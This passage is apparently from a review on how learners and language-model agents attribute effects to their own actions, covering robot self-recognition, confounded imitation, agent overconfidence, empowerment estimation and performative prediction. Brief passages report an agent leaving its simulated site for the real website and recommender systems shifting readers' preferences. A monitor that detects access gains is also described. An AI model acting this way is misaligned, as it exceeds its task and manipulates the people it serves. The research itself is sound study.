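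That is very strong evidence against this simple version of the comparator model as an account of what people feel in such a task. It doesn't settle why they feel it, because a tendency to take credit for success would produce the same pattern, and the experiments did not record whether participants noticed their misses. For the design of a learner, the result is mainly a warning. People felt in control of hits they had not made, and an agent that compared outcomes only with its goals would take credit for good luck in the same way.

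Zaadnoordijk and colleagues raise a problem for artificial agents. A match shows only that a prediction equals an observation. The claim "my action caused this event" adds a causal relation and identifies the action as one's own. Their example is a robot that learned to predict the noise of its own motors and filter it out. The robot might simply be sorting sounds into two groups that its designers call "self" and "other", the designers might have programmed those labels into it, or the robot might infer from the match that its own movement caused the sound. Only the last of these could amount to a sense of agency, and the inference would be essential to it.

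Predicting a change correctly doesn't show that the agent caused it. Suppose a timer turns the lamp off at eleven every night, and the agent presses the colour switch at eleven. An accurate forward model correctly predicts that the colour will change and that the light will go out, but the agent caused only the colour change. To tell the two apart, the learner also has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the press.

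### A robot in front of a mirror

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, avoided part of this problem by making the robot's movements hard to predict from outside. Their robot had a camera and an arm with seven joints, and it waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror. The pause between movements varied at random within a range of three seconds. The robot spent about ten seconds learning to predict where the moving patch in the image would be for each position of its joints. It then kept waving and added up evidence. For a single coordinate, each observation contributed

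−½(e²/σ² + ln 2πσ²) + ln p

where e is the error of the prediction, σ is the typical size of the error, and p is the probability that the motion in the image resulted from the robot's own command. A second network estimated p. Lanillos and colleagues had trained it beforehand on how the image changes when the robot moves its hand.

They tested the robot ten times in each of ten random positions, and it identified the reflection as itself every time. It then faced a similar robot that made the same movements with its own random pauses, and later a person who tried to copy it. It classified both as something else in every trial.

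The random pauses serve much the same purpose as tossing a coin to decide whether to press the lamp's switch. If two robots each wait a random time of up to three seconds, they start within a tenth of a second of each other about 6.6% of the time. The chance of this happening three times in a row is about 1 in 3,500. Coincidence can easily explain one matching start, but it soon becomes implausible over several. The agent whose light went out had only one event to go on.

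Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly synchronised robot would fool the system. The method also assumes that only one patch of the image is moving, so it would need better vision to pick out the robot's own arm when other things are moving too. It differs from the mirror test that biologists use with animals, in which the animal has to connect a mark in the reflection with its own body.

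### A minimal network and its record of acting

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studied attribution in a much simpler system. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, received four channels of wave-like signals with added noise and predicted their next values. The network had 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters. It also produced an action, a number computed from its internal state, and the program added twice this number to the first channel. The action did not affect the other three channels.

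In the control condition, the program added random noise to the first channel instead of the network's action. The noise had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (the degree to which each value resembles earlier ones) as the actions, but did not depend on the network's state. Ye then removed the added signal for 2,000 steps. The network that had been acting recovered to 74.8% of its original prediction accuracy, and the control network to 57.2%.

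Ye interprets the gap as a sign that the first network had implicitly separated its own effects from the rest of the signal. A simpler possible explanation is that the action was easy to predict, because it was a fixed function of the same state that the network used for its predictions, while the control noise was only partly predictable. An outside signal as predictable as the action would have been a better control. Ye also reports only one run of this test.

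Another experiment trained both networks to encode whether they were currently acting, and they reached accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. Ye then stopped training and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps with their weights frozen. Accuracy was 94.9% for the network whose actions affected its input and 53.9%, close to chance, for the control. Ye calls this decisive evidence that a representation of one's own activity lasts only if it helps with prediction. But frozen weights cannot decay, and the control may have scored well earlier because continual training kept adjusting it to recent data. In that case, the result shows poor generalisation rather than the loss of something the network had learned.

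The most useful finding for attribution concerns memory. Ye tested whether the network's state revealed that it had acted within the last 50 steps, after the action had stopped. Even with training for this purpose, a simple classifier detected only 12.3% of such moments. Ye then gave the network one more input, a fading trace of its own activity:

τ(t) = 0.95 · τ(t − 1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|

where a(t) is the action at time t. Detection rose to 56.5%. This is not surprising, because the new input is itself a record of recent action. However, it does show that a network can make good predictions about a signal it affects without keeping a usable record of having acted. The trace records only how strongly the network acted and not in which direction, and it loses half its value in about 14 steps.

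### Comparing two predictions

Ye also proposes a measure called *agency gain*. One predictor receives the network's state and its action, and the other receives only the state. The gain is the difference between their squared errors:

agency gain = ‖o − ô₋‖² − ‖o − ô₊‖²

where o is the actual observation, ô₊ is the prediction made with the action, and ô₋ is the prediction made without it.

This measure gives the right result for the lamp at eleven o'clock. Both predictors predict that the light will go out, so the gain for the bulb is zero. Suppose the agent presses the colour switch on one night in three, and tonight the colour changes from 0 to 1. The predictor that receives the action outputs 1. The other outputs 1/3, so its squared error is 0.44, and the gain is also 0.44.

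But if the agent presses the colour switch every night at eleven, the second predictor learns to predict the change too, and the gain falls to zero even though the agent still causes the change. Predicting what would follow a no-op avoids this problem, because that prediction stays at 0 whatever the agent's habits are. Ye had the same problem when training the network to increase its agency gain directly. Over five runs, the action settled at a nearly constant value, and knowing it no longer improved the predictions. Choosing among four candidate actions by how much the two predictors disagreed worked much better, and knowing the action then reduced prediction error by about 84%.

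Ye defines a self-representation as part of the network's state that improves its predictions, that a simple classifier can read, and that persists without further training. The network arguably has something like this, a signal for "I am acting" or "I acted recently". But it has no body, and it can't tell one of its past actions from another. When Ye added a second agent, the network detected fewer than 3% of the moments that followed that agent's actions. So "self" refers to a narrow technical property here, and Ye makes no claim about consciousness.

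Detecting one's own effects also need not change later behaviour. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's comparison of predictors in a small agent whose most tempting action led to delayed harm. In one version, the agent also made slow, lasting changes to its preferences, in proportion to

ownership × agency × salience

where the three numbers measure whether the experience was the agent's own, whether its action had caused the event, and whether the event mattered. Agency gain was almost the same with and without these changes (0.828 and 0.825). After Han erased the memory of individual events, the first version still avoided the harmful action in every run, and the second never did. The contrast partly follows from the design, since the second version had no other place to store what it had learned. The product has a more interesting consequence. An event that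 somebody else caused has an agency of zero and therefore leaves no trace, whereas averaging the three numbers would still give it two thirds of full credit.

### How children and adults choose what to act on

Infants seem to look for effects of their own actions very early. In a classic experiment, researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, and three-month-old babies kick more when kicking moves it. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues point out that the babies may not understand causes, because simulations with a simpler mechanism produce the same behaviour. They learn more from what happens when the researcher disconnects the ribbon. Some babies' brain activity then showed that an expectation had failed, and the same babies also made a burst of extra kicks, as if to find out what had gone wrong.

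Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, cite later work in which babies alternated between kicking and lying still. A learner that wanted to compare action with inaction would do the same. Yiu and colleagues argue that people look for situations with high empowerment, and that doing so helps them to discover causes. They tested part of this idea with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, who watched a narrator drop stars into the slots of three machines:

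- The "controllable" machine produced a star of the same size whichever slot the narrator used.
- The "variable" machine produced stars of three sizes at random.
- The "controllable and variable" machine produced a large, medium or small star from the large, medium or small slot.

For the third machine, the choice of slot carries up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the star's size, and for the other two it carries none.

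The participants then had to produce things they had not seen the machines make. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the new extra-small slot on the third machine. Chance was 33%, according to Yiu and colleagues. When making hats of particular sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Both groups also did better than chance at making light bulbs of a given brightness.

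A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. On one, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness and size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep for making bigger things, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. Even the children could mostly ignore a noticeable change they couldn't control.

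These results show that people can find the controllable feature and use it for a purpose. They are weaker evidence that people seek control for its own sake, because most tasks specified a result that only one machine could reliably produce. In the first study, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the third machine as the one they would keep to make new things. Only 59% of the adults chose it as the one they would keep to play with, and the children's choices for play were spread almost evenly over the three machines.

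The studies are also about ability, not attribution. No star appeared unless someone had used a machine, so participants never had to decide whether they had caused one. The random machine shows the difference, because a person who drops a star into it causes the next star to appear but has no control over its size.

### From control to attribution

A representation of controllable factors narrows down which changes an agent could have caused. If the picture in the lamp room changes when the agent presses the switch, the agent can rule itself out as the cause, because none of its actions affect the picture. If the representation also includes daylight, the agent can rule itself out when the bulb fails at noon.

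The ratio that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use to compare an action with a no-op can also be used to calculate the probability that the press made the difference in the power-cut example. Under the assumptions of that example, this probability is 1 − 1/ratio. The ratio is 0.905/0.05 ≈ 18 on the calm night and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 on the stormy one, so the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.47, as before. Their method was not designed for attribution, but an agent that had learned these ratios accurately could use them for it. Selectivity and empowerment do not require the agent to learn what happens after a no-op, so they don't provide this probability.

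An inverse model, which infers an action from the images before and after it, can be misleading if the agent keeps no record of its own actions. If a power cut puts the light out while the agent is idle, the most likely action given the two images is a press of the power switch. The agent needs its own record to know that it pressed nothing. An efference copy is such a record, and Haggard points out that it is private. Another person's movement may look the same as one's own, but it does not produce a copy in one's own brain.

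If the agent acts once a second and an effect can take up to a minute to appear, each change has about 60 candidate causes. A fading trace like Ye's would be too short and would not distinguish between the actions. To handle such delays, the agent would have to store what it did and when, then estimate what would have happened without one of those actions. Ye's main tests avoid this problem by giving the predictor the right action at the right time, and Ye leaves longer delays to future work.

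A learner may also need a model of other agents, because comparing what happened with what would have happened under a no-op (doing nothing) can fail when two agents act at once. Suppose the lamp's wiring has two breakers, either of which cuts the power, and the agent opens one just as the resident opens the other. The light would have gone out even if the agent had done nothing, so by this comparison the agent did not cause the change. By the same reasoning, neither did the resident. To see that they put the light out together, the agent would also have to predict what would have happened if neither had acted, which requires modeling the resident's actions separately from the rest of the world.

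## What do language-model agents know about their own influence?

The agents described so far learn from the results of their actions. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, to choose actions such as clicking a link or running a command. The model learns first from huge collections of text that people wrote, and only later, if at all, from the results of its own output. The model's first training data resemble the log of the resident's evenings, in which presses of the switch correlated with the programme on the screen because the hour determined both.

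### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small game to show what can go wrong. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which leave out what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

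Now the model plays in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, using the learned probabilities of 1/2 each, and opens box 1. In every record where the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. If the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises from 1/2 to 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had opened that one. The true probability is still 1/2, because the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize was.

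Let θ be the location of the prize and a the choice of box. For a choice that the model merely observes, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)

The factor P(a | θ) is 1 if the prize is in the chosen box and 0 if it isn't, because the expert knows where the prize is. The model's own choice did not depend on θ, so the model should treat it as an intervention and drop this factor. That leaves P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, so the model can learn where the prize is only from what it finds in the box.

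The error can grow over several steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model also treats its own pull as the expert's, it instead raises that probability to 0.33 and becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again, despite the loss.

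Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with this error, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of those, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. In the three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

The error occurs only when a factor hidden from the model influenced the people in the data. If the boxes were transparent, the model would know as much as the expert, and its choice would not mislead anyone. Text has many such factors. For example, a person who writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers has usually seen the menu, so a model that guesses "cheeseburgers" may carry on as if it had seen the menu too.

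### What changes when a model learns by acting

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where an expert is available during training. The model predicts what the expert would do and then makes its own choice. The expert reveals the ideal choice, and training improves the prediction. Because the history now contains the model's own choices, the model learns not to treat them as evidence of hidden knowledge. This doesn't work with recordings alone, because if the model opens a different box from the one the expert opened, the recording can't show what would have happened next. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) adds a network that infers the hidden factor, and uses this network both to train the imitator and to guide it when it acts.

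An agent can learn from results instead of from an expert. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this with a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and five varied at random. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It therefore predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though it was guessing their positions.

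Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it on these games. Its predictions about whether the lock would open became much more accurate, and the KL divergence between them and the true probabilities fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after), since it still lacked the rest of the code.

They also describe how a model can misjudge its own future actions. In their example, a player plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond play a heart later. A model that imitates winners will therefore start with a heart two times in three. But if it started with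 a diamond, it would always play two more and win, because every winner who started that way did. The model underestimates its own control because it predicts its later moves from what average players do.

Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy in finite games if the starting policy tries every action. They also tested it on noughts and crosses, with a small model playing against an opponent that moved at random. Two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when it played first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

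Developers of chat assistants also train models on their own output, using human ratings or test results as feedback. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may reduce both errors, but their experiments don't include a full-scale language model.

### Signs in larger models

A direct test would be to hide a fact from a language model, let it guess, and measure whether guessing alone raises its confidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. The experimenters gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The experimenters also rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong.

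The more errors the history contained, the less often the model added correctly on turn 100, even though the scoring ignored whether the previous total was right. Larger models were also affected, including some with more than 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect after an error-free history. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly rather than to continue the text in the same manner, or that the models may attend less to old answers.

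The hidden factor here would be the reliability of whoever wrote the earlier answers. It isn't clearly a mistake for a model to infer this from its own record, since past errors usually predict future ones. The experiment shows that models can treat text under their own name as evidence, but it doesn't isolate the error in the two-box game.

Estimates of success provide more indirect evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan (2025) found that every language model tested overestimated its chance of completing tasks. Several leading models of the time became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. We would expect this if the models took their own steps as signs of competence, but ordinary optimism would look the same. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor decisions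 came mainly from overestimating their chances.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Giving an agent more information about what it had done did not reliably help it judge the result. The best-calibrated estimates came from prompts that told the agent to look for bugs.

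Some language models still overestimated their own success in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. On one benchmark, the average prediction exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

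### What competence at long tasks requires

An agent could hardly complete long tasks if it were wrong about most of the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalize this intuition as a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An outsider can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

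√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An outsider can learn how reliably an agent controls something by watching its choices, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability. Suppose a badly wired lamp has a switch that works nine times in ten. The outsider offers the agent two goals, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. Both goals require it to press the switch on 100 occasions when the bulb is off. The first is met if the bulb lights at most k times, and the second if it lights more than k times. A competent agent chooses the second goal if k is 50 and the first if k is 98. Its choice changes when k is near 90, so the outsider can infer that the switch works about 90% of the time.

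For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 with goals of up to 101 subgoals, and at most 0.014 with up to 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To light the bulb in one step, it has to know that pressing the switch is better than not pressing it, but the best choice is the same whether the switch works 60% or 99% of the time.

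Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. An agent that chooses at random in a fully observed world must still encode that world, though the proof requires δ to be below 1/2 and the estimate is less precise.

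The transition probabilities for each action are enough to calculate empowerment, the most information an agent's choices can carry about its future. In this sense, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions has encoded how much influence it has. But Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that the policy contains a world model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The agent may also lack accurate estimates for rare transitions, and it may not know which of two variables affects the other if they change together.

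The theorem's assumptions fit a language-model agent poorly. Deleting a file without a backup can't be undone, so an agent can't always get from one state to any other. What the theorem implies also depends on the set of goals. Competence at thousands of programming tasks implies a model of how code responds to edits, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a model of how users respond to the agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on policies, and trains language models to simulate the environments in which agents work.

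### Measuring influence from outside

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure influence from records of what agents did. They estimate effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual choices carry about later states, by averaging

log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

where s is the current state, a is the action, and s* is a state drawn at random from later in the same record. If an agent turns left or right equally often at a fork and never comes back, each turn doubles the probability of where it ends up, which gives 1 bit.

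These probabilities are hard to estimate by counting because different wordings can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at 2,1". The method, EELMA, turns each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains two scores to distinguish the true later observation from others. One score uses the current observation and the action, and the other uses only the observation. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm above.

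In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values calculated directly. When Song and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, the typical error in the grid world was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for direct counting. When they removed the prompt's instruction to reason before acting, the agents' estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

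They also tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on simulated websites. On three of the four types of site, models with higher empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Shopping sites showed no such relation, and the correlation across all sites was only 0.39.

Some high scores were misleading. On a copy of Reddit, one model went to the real website in 40% of its runs, which raised its score but didn't help with its task. In a test where agents handled customers' requests for a shop, small models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

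The method did pick out some important actions. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score comes from the approximation. A monitor could use such a jump in score to detect that an agent had gained access to something, without needing a list of forbidden actions.

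Even an accurate estimate may not measure the effect of an action. The prompts gave agents different goals, and EELMA doesn't control for the goal. Suppose a prompt tells an agent to go left or right, and the agent first writes its destination in a note that nobody reads. The note would score up to 1 bit because it predicts where the agent will be, although it changes nothing. The goal is a confounder, as the hour was in the resident's log. The direct calculations would share this flaw, so EELMA's agreement with them can't rule it out.

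An estimate of an agent's influence is made from the outside, so it does not show that the agent represents that influence. A thermostat has a large effect on a room's temperature without representing that effect. Similarly, a language-model agent that logs in and then uses its new permissions may be following a familiar pattern from its training text. To find out what the agent represents, an experimenter has to ask it what its actions would do or look for the answer inside the network.

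### Knowing what a move will do

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,194 decisions by an agent that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. The agent used gpt-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights. The model received the whole grid as text before every move and could reason before choosing.

To estimate the model's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained small networks to read the agent's position, the key and the door from the model's internal activity. They then estimated how much the agent valued each state from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is how much value the agent loses by making its chosen move instead of the best move given those beliefs. It fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards. The decoded beliefs about the state became less precise during reasoning, so the gap did not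 shrink because of a clearer picture of the grid.

The researchers also asked the model about the grid in separate queries, including whether a given move would hit a wall. In 33 states from runs that had gone wrong, it answered 94% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly on the first try. In three decisions they examined closely, the agent had walked into a wall even though the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. We can't tell from three selected cases how common this is, and the separate question may also have drawn out information that the model didn't use when it acted. But the cases do show that answering correctly about an action's effect doesn't guarantee that the agent will take that effect into account when it acts.

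When the model changed its preferred move during reasoning, it had rarely just corrected a belief about the current state. The part of the study that tracked this recorded 682 such changes, and in only 14 of them did any of the model's six reports about the state become right or wrong at the same time.

Text in the model's reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. The researchers inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6%. The inserted claim contained no new information about the grid, but the model treated it as the result of earlier reasoning. Relying on earlier reasoning usually makes sense because it comes from studying the grid. The danger, as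 in the two-box game, is that the model can't distinguish a conclusion based on evidence from one that isn't.

### Believed control and actual control

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish two versions of empowerment that could help measure such errors. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, so it measures how much control the agent believes it has. An agent that thinks the badly wired switch always works has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit over the bulb but an objective empowerment of 0.53 bits, so it overestimates its control by 0.47 bits.

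Wilson and colleagues' worked example is a simulated T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and a shock at the end of the other. An agent that enters either arm stays there, but it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right offer the same even chance of cheese, so they count as one option and the cue as another, and empowerment is 1 bit. After the agent sees the cue, all three actions have different expected results, and empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. In either arm it is zero. The example shows how information can increase control. But they set the agent's beliefs to the truth, so the two versions of empowerment are always equal, and the example doesn't test whether the measure detects mistaken beliefs. It also doesn't involve a language model.

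The difference in bits can also fail to reveal serious mistakes. Suppose an agent believes that the bulb with the badly wired switch lights nine times in ten when the agent does nothing and one time in ten when it presses, but the reverse is true. The agent's subjective empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as the objective value, although it is wrong about both actions.

The two-box game has the same result. For a player who doesn't know where the prize is, either box gives an even chance, so the choice carries no information about winning. The deluded model expects to win whichever box it opens, so by its own beliefs the choice carries no information either. Both versions of empowerment are zero, so the difference between them is also zero and doesn't reveal the delusion. Comparing the model's predictions with the actual odds would reveal it, since the model predicts a win with probability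 1 and wins half the time. An experimenter could test a language model this way by asking for the probability of each outcome after each available action and comparing the answers with a simulator.

### Effects through people, markets and training data

Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture an agent's indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. For a system that talks to many people, this indirect influence may be a large part of its total influence.

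In 2020 David Krueger and co-authors coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. A program that recommends news can get more clicks by finding articles that suit its readers, or by gradually changing the readers so that they click on whatever is easiest to supply. In Krueger and co-authors' simulations, learners could start to use the second method when an outer process selected among them for their results over a longer period, even though each learner's own objective was short-term.

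*Performative prediction*, a framework that Juan Perdomo and co-authors proposed in the same year, deals with forecasts that change what they forecast. Suppose a restaurant publishes a forecast of how many people will come, and a high forecast keeps some of them away, so that a forecast of F brings 120 − F/2 people. A forecast of 100 brings 70 people. The restaurant retrains its model and forecasts 70, which brings 85. A forecast of 85 then brings 77.5, and with further retraining both the forecast and the attendance settle at 80. Perdomo and co-authors call this point *performatively stable*, because the model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces.

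At that point the forecast is right every night, but because it never changes, recent data contain no sign that it has any effect. The model would have to vary its forecast to discover its influence, just as an agent has to press a switch to find out what the switch does.

Selecting forecasters for accuracy can also favour harmful forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a published forecast of certain failure would make its customers withdraw their money and bring it down. A forecast of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 100% has an error of zero because it causes the failure it predicts. A process that keeps the forecaster with the lowest error after publication will therefore favour the one whose forecast makes the bank fail.

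Ortega and colleagues also consider a language model whose text becomes part of the web pages used for its next round of training. The new model would treat its predecessor's guess about the cheeseburgers as if it came from someone who had read the menu, so retraining would reinforce the error. The padlock model improved because its new data recorded whether the lock had opened, but web pages usually don't record whether anyone checked a claim.

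The control objectives in the earlier sections mostly miss such effects. Selectivity and one-step inverse models compare observations just before and just after an action, but a reader's opinion may take months to change. Even over a longer period, the change may never appear in anything the agent observes. Most chat systems, for example, receive no information about what a user does after the conversation ends.

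The effect of a single action may also be too small to notice. Suppose a system tosses a coin for each user to decide whether to recommend a product, and the recommendation raises the chance of a purchase from 50% to 51%. Each toss carries only about 0.00007 bits about that user's purchase. If one toss instead decides for a million users, total purchases will be close to either 500,000 or 510,000, typically varying by about 500. The total then reveals the result of the toss almost perfectly, so the toss carries nearly 1 bit about it. An objective that scores one action in one conversation would score the influence as negligible, although the system as a whole changes the behaviour of 10,000 people.

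Comparing an action with a no-op has the same weakness. If one copy of a trading model does nothing for a moment while thousands of other copies keep trading, the price hardly moves. The relevant comparison is with a market where none of the copies trade, or where all of them follow a different policy. An individual agent can't make that comparison, but a developer sometimes can, for example by giving one version of a model to people in some towns and another version to people in the rest, then comparing the towns months later. This works less well if people in different towns influence one another, and a market with a single price has no separate group to compare.
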